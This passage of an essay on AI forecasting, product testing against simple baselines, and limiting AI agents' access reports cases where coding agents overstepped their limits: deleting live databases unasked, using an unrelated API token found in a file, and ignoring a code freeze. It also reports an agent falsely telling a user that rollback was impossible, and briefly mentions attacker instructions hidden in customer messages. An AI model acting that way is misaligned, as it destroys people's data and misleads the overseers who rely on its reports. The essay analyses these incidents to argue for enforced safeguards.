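In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Four concerned AI, three of them about benchmark scores and one about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the results that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI reached in July 2025,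 the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

A single event that a forecaster gave a 10% chance doesn't prove the forecaster wrong by happening. Four such results in the same direction are stronger evidence, but weaker than four unrelated results would be, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected far cheaper green hydrogen, and far more carbon capture from the air, than the world had by 2024. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur.

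Experts were still cautious in late 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous maths problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one about ten months later, though validating the result could take several years. The forecast didn't rule out such an early solution, but a 60% chance over 15 years suggests that the median expert didn't expect one in the first year.

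Some forecasters did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But by November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had calculated from METR's estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not projected AI to reach until five months later. They called this very unexpected.

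Whether AI forecasts seem too high or too low depends heavily on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, tracks the "loudest public predictions". By September it had marked four of the five settled ones as misses, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who follows the news mainly hears predictions of this kind, and can reasonably conclude that AI is overhyped even though most forecasters are guessing too low.

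### Parnas on letters and neural networks

Even experts in computing can misjudge what AI can do. In his 2017 column for Communications of the ACM, Parnas wrote that websites could keep programs out by asking visitors to type distorted letters "because the character recognition problem has not been solved". But Google had already announced in 2014 that one of its neural networks could read the hardest of its own distorted-text puzzles with over 99% accuracy.

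Parnas also wrote that conventional programs were generally more efficient than neural networks and had beaten them in several experiments. Today's language models are neural networks, and nobody has written a conventional program that can hold a conversation or find proofs as they do. Parnas was right about problems that people know an exact method for solving, such as adding up a payroll, but he did not foresee how many useful tasks have no such method. When there is one, a conventional program still costs less to run and is more dependable.

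Parnas's mistake is easy to understand. As a student, he had watched AI researchers ask people how they told an 8 from a B, turn the answers into rules, and find that the rules failed. He knew that people could not explain how they read, so a program built from their explanations was bound to do badly. Neural networks avoided this problem by learning from examples. Parnas knew about machine learning, but he dismissed it as a restricted form of statistics that may fail in unusual situations. His warning about unusual situations still holds, and it does not depend on his low estimate of what such programs could do.

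### Why intuition goes wrong

Most people form their picture of AI from examples that someone else has picked. If a system succeeds at 60% of tasks, a seller can show five real successes and a critic can post five real failures, but people who see only these examples can't tell what the success rate is. Parnas warned that demonstrations mislead because the demonstrator avoids the situations in which the system fails. In the 1960s, he and others thought a fellow student's box must be very intelligent because it beat everyone at a coin-guessing game. It only recorded its opponent's past moves and predicted that the pattern would repeat, so anyone who knew this could beat it.

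Blunders mislead in the same way, and people remember them for longer. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of them describes playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. The chatbot goes first, loses every round, and then attributes the result to the human's skill at reading robot minds. The story is funny and a fair illustration of missing context, but the published version already includes a note that a newer technique had fixed another fault they discussed, in image generation.

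Because AI's abilities are so uneven, even a good sample of its work on one kind of task is a poor guide to its work on another. A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly handle a routine office job, so employers can sensibly infer one ability from the other. In 2026 AI reached 94% on FrontierMath. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat a paid professional on only 16.1% of a set of real freelance projects. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included tasks that call for judgement as well as coding. They had models design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI's abilities are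 uneven partly because developers can more easily train models by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, than where success is vague or slow to appear.

Even an accurate impression of what AI can do is soon out of date. The 16.1% figure for freelance projects was 2.5% when the benchmark came out. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true at the time, and that the models are now close. He adds that models can now count the r's in "strawberry", after people had long cited their failure to do so as proof of how little they understood.

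### What a poor forecasting record leaves standing

Defenders of plain judgement can reply that a buyer who distrusts a seller's claims only has to test the product on sale, which requires no forecast. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues used the title of a May 2026 essay to ask whether Google's AI agents really built an operating system for $916. A buyer can ask a seller that kind of question and still expect AI to improve very fast.

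METR's first trial supports this reply, since a coin flip and a record of hours were enough to expose an error of about 40 percentage points. But the developers had used the tools for many hours without noticing the error, so a buyer can't count a few weeks of satisfied use as a test. A test has to compare work done with the system to the same kind of work done without it.

The reply also doesn't help with tasks that nobody thinks of testing. A manager who decided in 2025 that AI could not do a certain job has no reason to run a trial, and the missed benefit won't appear in any report. The remedy is to date every judgement, including decisions not to use AI, and to try the task again when a much better model comes out. This takes little effort, but few people who think common sense has settled the question will see the need for it.

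Underestimating a system can do more harm when someone is deciding what it may access. An administrator who thinks an agent is too clumsy to find a password in an old folder may leave the password there. Under the rule of least privilege, the agent would have no access to the folder, whatever the administrator thought of its abilities. A backup also protects files whether a weak system or a strong one deletes them. The prevention claim therefore remains fairly plausible despite people's poor record of forecasting what AI can do, at least for precautions that don't require anyone to guess how able the system is, which excludes choosing tasks by intuition.

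The sufficiency claim is harder to defend. It assumes that the failures which get past simple checks are rare or mild. That is partly a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, because a more capable system can do more damage with the same access. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. The priority claim also depends on a forecast, of what further spending on capability will achieve. The belief that progress was about to stall is no longer a good reason to move that money, but the need for better checks on more capable systems still is.

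## Testing a system on local cases and against a simple method

A buyer who distrusts both the seller's claims and their own intuition can run a system on cases from their own organisation and count its mistakes. The count is more informative when compared with a simple method's results on the same cases, because a system can work as its maker promised and still do no better than a simple calculation. Coyne advises public bodies to ask whether they can test a product themselves before they commit to it. Hundreds of American hospitals started using a sepsis prediction tool before any independent team had published such a test of it.

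### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell in the first hours whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold.

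Epic's documents list an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They used scores the model had already produced at their own hospital for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the threshold the hospital used, the model caught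 33% of the sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of the other patients.

Singh attributed the gap between the two AUC figures to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Its developers had therefore built a model to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to a hospital or its patients, but he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

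Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that they had used a low threshold, suited to a team that "wants to cast a wide net". A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them. It would not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about tuning was better, and the company later built the model's next version around it.

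### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a test catches, here 33%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 83%. A nurse cannot judge from these two figures alone how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on how common the disease is. If 7% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, 70 have it and 930 do not. The model catches about 23 of the 70 (33%) and misses 47. It also raises an alert for about 158 of the 930 (17%).

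| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About one alert in eight is right. In general, if p is the share of patients with the disease,

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If half the patients had sepsis, about two in three of the same model's alerts would be correct. A seller who tests a product on a sample with a high share of sick patients can therefore report an accurate figure that the product won't match on an ordinary ward. For half the alerts to be correct when 7% of patients have sepsis, with the same sensitivity, the share of healthy patients who set off an alert would have to fall from 17% to about 2.5%.

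Overall accuracy is even less useful. The model classifies 795 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule that never raised an alert would classify 930 correctly but miss every patient who needed one.

Alerts that are right one time in eight may still be worthwhile, because looking at a patient again takes a few minutes and catching sepsis early may save a life. But an alert only helps if it tells the staff something they don't know. In the Michigan data, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 183 of those involved a patient who had sepsis and did not receive timely antibiotics. That is 38 alerted stays for each patient the alert might have helped. Staff stop reading alerts that are so rarely useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, although workload was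 part of the reason.

A hospital with no statisticians could have discovered most of this in a month by having someone read the records of patients who set off alerts and of patients diagnosed with sepsis. With only 70 sepsis cases, an estimate of 33% sensitivity has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. That is too wide for a journal, but narrow enough to distinguish a model that detects a third of cases from one that detects two thirds.

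### What Epic changed and what later tests found

Other hospitals got different results from the same model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and 7.6% of its alerts were right. The median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, across which performance also varied. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, later pooled the published tests of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of those tests concerned its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's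 *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic had begun recommending this retraining before clinical use and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes addressed faults that the outside tests had found.

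*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version. It covers 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model first. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
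|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at least one of these health systems would have been wrong to reject it because of Michigan's bad experience. The thresholds differ as much as the accuracy does, and if Michigan had used MetroHealth's setting of 35, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, and report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

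These four health systems were already acting on the model's alerts when the researchers evaluated it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have added to the cases that were then counted as correct predictions. The recorded sepsis rate did not rise after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

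A silent trial avoids the problem. The system runs on live cases and stores its output where nobody treating patients can see it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston, ran the new version this way on 198,494 patient visits before considering clinical use. The researchers scored the same output against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 of the patients had sepsis and the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. A buyer has to settle what counts as a correct answer before the trial starts, or they will be tempted to choose the definition that gives the best figure.

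The most recent evaluation found the weakest performance. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used a silent run covering 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They first evaluated the model in the usual way, with one score per patient. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then evaluated the model hour by hour, as a nurse would experience it, checking whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

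Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one fires, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts were silencing later correct ones. Their hospitals had used the general version of the model without retraining it, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that retraining would help. When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions with a 12-hour window, they found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to retraining.

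All these studies measured predictions, and none was designed to find out whether fewer patients died. There is some evidence on that question for TREWS, a rival system from Johns Hopkins University. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* links TREWS's better record partly to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design it.

### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) include the Epic model among many examples in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that debates about the ethics of AI usually skip the question of whether a product works. They started with a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm. Some systems had been given an impossible task, such as judging criminality from a face. Others had engineering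 faults, failed in real use, or could not do what their sellers claimed.

A short trial on local cases can expose a faulty system before anyone relies on it. In 2015 the company that ran English tests for British visa applicants used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit the exam. It classed 97% of UK tests as suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and did not at that stage consult anyone who had it. It could first have asked the company to run the software on recordings of people known to have taken their own tests, and counted how many the software flagged.

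A trial has to use the same settings that staff will use. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition service on members of Congress, the service wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that police should require 95% or 99% confidence for a match. But the ACLU had used the default setting, Amazon's promotional material used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it had not known it needed to change anything.

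Raji and colleagues picked their cases because something had gone wrong, so the collection can't show what share of AI products fail. They also didn't count how many of the failures a trial would have caught. Some happened only because of an attack or a use that nobody had planned for. New York's transit authority tested face recognition, reportedly found an error rate of 100%, and went ahead anyway. The paper treats worries about AI that works too well as extremely premature, which was easier to believe in 2022. It is still strong support for the prevention claim because so many of the failures were crude. However, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprints Raji and colleagues' classification, warns that some faults appear only in realistic use, and that even an informative evaluation may miss them.

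### Why crude formulas are hard to beat

A product that works may still be a waste of money if something much simpler works just as well. The classic evidence is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared three ways of predicting how professors would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. The predictions used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college.

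The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. A formula with weights fitted to past students reached 0.38 on students left out of the fitting. Dawes then put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, which gave 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, and every student in the sample had already been admitted, which tends to lower correlations. But many other studies found the same pattern, and Dawes knew of none in which human judgement beat a statistical formula when both used the same recorded facts.

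His most famous formula predicts whether a marriage is happy by subtracting how often the couple fights from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts that all 12 unhappy couples in the first sample fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the reverse.

Equal weights do so well partly because exact weights matter less than people expect. Suppose two measures have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the ideal formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. Equally weighted scores will correlate at 0.98 with the ideal ones. Whether a measure counts for or against the applicant matters far more. If the second measure should have counted against the applicant, with ideal weights of 2 and −1, the correlation drops to 0.5.

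Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample used to fit them. Dawes reports that an analyst needs some 15 or 20 cases per measure before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. A hospital that records 30 measures per case would need about 450 to 600 past cases, so 100 would be far too few.

Dawes argued that people are good at knowing what to look for and whether it makes an outcome more or less likely, but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that used their recorded observations did. People can therefore use common sense to choose what goes into a baseline, but the baseline will often predict better than their own overall judgement.

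### Reoffending, family life and genes

Many later researchers have made the same comparison with complex systems. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. They gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, with seven facts about each. Individual participants were right about 62% of the time, and the majority vote of a group of 20 was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right for 65% of the same defendants. A formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right for about 67%.

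Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each guess whether they were right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin et al., 2020) found that without that feedback, and with more information to weigh, people did worse than the algorithms. This restores the case for using a formula instead of human judgment, but it gives a court no reason to pay for COMPAS when a formula with two inputs predicts about as well.

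The Fragile Families Challenge tested many more methods. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, and the organisers scored every entry on outcome data they had kept hidden. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables predicted almost as well as the best entries. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, so larger datasets might favour the complex methods more. Still, if a vendor promises to predict evictions from similar records, an agency has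 good reason to ask first how well a four-variable regression does.

In biology, comparing deep-learning models with a simple method set off an argument. Researchers want to predict how a cell's genes will respond when one or two of them are turned up or down, because laboratory experiments can't cover every combination. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, published in Nature Methods, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models on this task. Five were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data before adapting them to particular tasks. For pairs of genes, the simple method was to add the effects of changing each gene alone. All seven models made larger errors than this sum. For genes whose alteration was not in the training data, no model consistently beat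 a linear formula or the average response.

Miller and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in their reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. Most genes barely react to any one change, so a forecast of the average scores well on the usual error measures but misses the few reactions a biologist cares about. Deep learning did better than the uninformative baselines on measures that give those reactions more weight. Beating such a baseline is a low standard, but the objection to the usual measures is sound and applies to purchases of any kind. A buyer who lets the seller choose the error measure gives the seller much control over the result.

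Also in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reported that their State model identified the responding genes with more than twice the accuracy of existing models. They had trained it on more than 100 million altered cells. Given this result, it was sensible to include "not yet" in the Nature Methods title.

### When the complex system wins

One reason to compare a complex system with a baseline is that the complex system sometimes wins by a wide margin. Biologists used to predict a protein's shape mainly by copying that of a similar protein whose shape they knew, which works poorly when there is no close relative. In a blind contest in 2020, entrants had to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports that the typical error of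 Google DeepMind's system was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Anyone who had concluded from Dawes that simple formulas always suffice would have missed a very useful scientific tool.

Dawes's conditions help to explain the difference. Adding up a few measures works when each points in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Better grades, for example, are a good sign at any test score. In a protein, the effect of one building block depends on which others end up beside it, and there is plenty of data to learn from. Both features favor a more complex method, and both are missing when predicting a person's life from survey answers.

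Much software work, such as fixing a bug, cannot be done with a short formula, so the baseline has to be a programmer working without the tool, or last year's model. In METR's pilot study, the newer model saved people so much time that a firm that stayed with the older one would have spent more on wages.

In *It's ML, not magic*, an essay on how to resist AI hype, Smerity suggests that investors also ask whether the business plan would work if people did the AI's job for free. A better model will not fix a plan that would fail even then.

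### How a good result can mislead

A trial can go wrong through leakage, where information the system would not have in real use gets into its training or its test. The system then scores well in the trial and badly afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields of research, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models lost their large apparent advantage over old-fashioned regression.

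Epic's first model had a fault of this sort. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a second Michigan team's study of about 77,000 patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model scored 87% with all predictions included, 63% with only those made before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture, where chance is 50%. The second version seems to have less of this problem. Its AUC under the definition it was trained on did not fall when Dutta and colleagues removed predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. It did drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, which is another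 sign of a doctor's suspicion.

Leakage can result simply from collecting data in the wrong order. In one Texan sample, Dawes's marriage formula had a correlation of 0.81 with happiness, compared with 0.40 in Oregon. The Texan couples had rated their marriages after weeks of counting their fights, and one person decided to divorce after seeing the tally. Dawes suspected that the counting had affected the ratings.

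If a baseline that should fail does well, the test may be leaking answers. Smerity describes tests in which a program answers questions about a picture, such as the colour of a girl's flowers. Programs that never saw the pictures sometimes beat more complex ones that did, because the wording of the questions gave away so many answers. A buyer can run a similar check by deleting the information a system should need and seeing whether its score drops sharply.

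With language models, leakage often comes from public test questions, which may be in the model's training text. A company's own unpublished cases are a better test, but they lose that advantage if the company sends them to the vendor and the vendor trains the next model on them. It therefore helps to withhold some cases from the vendor.

Small trials also tend to miss rare failures. A trial of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and showing that serious errors are rarer than that takes at least thousands of cases. This matters little for a tool that sorts complaints, but if a system's worst error could kill someone, a clean record over 100 cases mainly shows that serious errors aren't common. Trials therefore support the sufficiency claim much less than they support the prevention claim.

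Even a large trial evaluates only the version tested. The 2021 Michigan result is weak evidence about Epic's second version, and a hospital that tests the general version has not tested the one it gets after retraining. Hospitals at least decide when to switch. A firm that rents a language model over the internet may find that the vendor has replaced it, and an update that improves the model on average can still make it worse at the one task the firm relies on. The firm can ask for a fixed version, keep its trial cases and correct answers on file, and rerun the cases after every change. Deciding on the correct answers is slow, but rerunning the cases afterwards takes very little work.

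## Limiting what a system can reach and change

A fault too rare to appear in a small trial can still do damage soon after an agent starts work. If one command in 10,000 does serious damage, an agent that runs 500 commands a day will cause such damage about every three weeks. An organisation can prepare for this by restricting what the agent can reach and change, even without knowing what will go wrong. A trial helps to estimate the error rate in the inequality for choosing tasks, and these limits reduce another term, the harm from each error.

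### Five limits and their price

Least privilege can prevent harmful actions. An agent that answers customers' questions about their orders needs an account that can read the order records. If that account can't change or delete anything, the database will refuse a deletion whether the agent misread its task, hit a bug or followed instructions that an attacker hid in a customer's message. Setting this up takes time because somebody has to work out what the task requires, and the agent will get stuck whenever that person forgot a permission it needs.

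Software teams also keep a test copy of their system, often called a staging environment, separate from the live one that customers use. An agent can then break the copy without harming anyone. But the team has to keep the copy up to date, and some faults show up only with real data. The separation must also be complete. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to change only a test copy. It misjudged where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead into another.

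A backup lets people recover what an agent deletes, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too. On 4 November 2026, Claude was renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to Cross, he got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Backups take up storage, and restoring one loses any changes made since. A single recent copy may not be enough. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that corrupted a file. Nobody noticed for days, and by then the backups contained the corrupted version.

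Spending caps limit how much an agent can buy. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. It chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30. At that price, a $50 cap would have stopped the database within four days. But a cap can also cut off legitimate work, and one on a live service may take a firm's website offline on its busiest day.

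The last limit is a delay on irreversible actions. When someone deletes a database, the hosting company hides it at once but waits, say, 48 hours to erase it, so anyone who notices the mistake in time can recover the data. But the customer pays for storage a little longer and can't erase sensitive data immediately. The delay may also cover fewer actions than people expect. In *Production Data Loss*, a support thread from May 2026, the customer muckenhammer-create had accidentally replaced a database's storage on the hosting service Railway. According to the reply, the 48-hour grace period applied if the customer had deleted the old storage, but not if they had wiped it.

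Backups and delays can't recall a sent email, reverse every payment or make a leaked password secret again. Al Hasan and Biswas found 44 incidents in which coding agents exposed secrets, including one where an agent read a local file while fixing an error and sent live passwords to an outside service's logs. To guard against such harm, the organisation has to rely on restricting what the agent can read and where it can send things.

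### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described this in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, responded in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

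The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do that it needed an API token, which works as a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account, including the power to delete live volumes.

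The agent sent a single command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain, it produced text saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but he conceded that the process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both may be partly right. The limits he lists control where a token works, and he does not mention one that restricts a token to managing domains. So a token that could manage the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

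The backups disappeared because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, as its documentation warned. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

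Railway did recover all of it. Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site for every customer, and that the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. When another customer lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In a separate thread, *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, the company told a customer that it did not offer data recovery for "user-initiated actions".

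A delay before deletion would have turned the incident into a short outage. Railway already had a 48-hour delay, but only for people who deleted a volume through its website. It has since extended the delay to commands sent by programs. A nightly backup with another company would have limited the loss to about a day of bookings. PocketOS could also have prevented the deletion by keeping the token out of every file the agent could read. Its separate staging environment gave little protection once the agent held a token that also worked in production.

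### Two more lost databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community called SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the main cause was that the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which nobody at SaaStr had expected. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried anyway and recovered the data. Separate databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit began introducing them within days.

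In the July 2026 case, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of his personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report based on his Reddit post. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool. One Prisma command compares two versions of a database's structure using a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes at the start of every run. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated plan, which left two tables missing entirely. The developer restored much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

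The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison, so a rule against deleting data might not have stopped it. If the agent's account had been able only to read the live database, the database would have rejected the wipe whatever the command was called. The developer could still have let the agent make its repairs on a copy.

In all three cases the missing precaution was simple and well known. That is good evidence for the prevention claim, although journalists and victims are more likely to publicise failures with an obvious lesson. It was harder to notice that the precaution was missing. PocketOS did not know what its token could do, and SaaStr did not know that it had only one database. An ordinary competent organisation can apply these limits, but it first has to find out what its agent can reach, and its software suppliers may not have made that easy.

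### Why written instructions are weaker than enforced limits

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and SaaStr had given Replit's agent eleven warnings in capital letters. A language model receives such instructions as text, along with the user's request, the files it opens and any error messages, and all of this influences what it does next. Training makes a model likely to follow an instruction but can't guarantee that it will. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane wrote, referring to the standing instructions that a company gives a model. An enforced limit is a separate program that checks each of the agent's requests and applies the same rule whatever led the agent to make the request.

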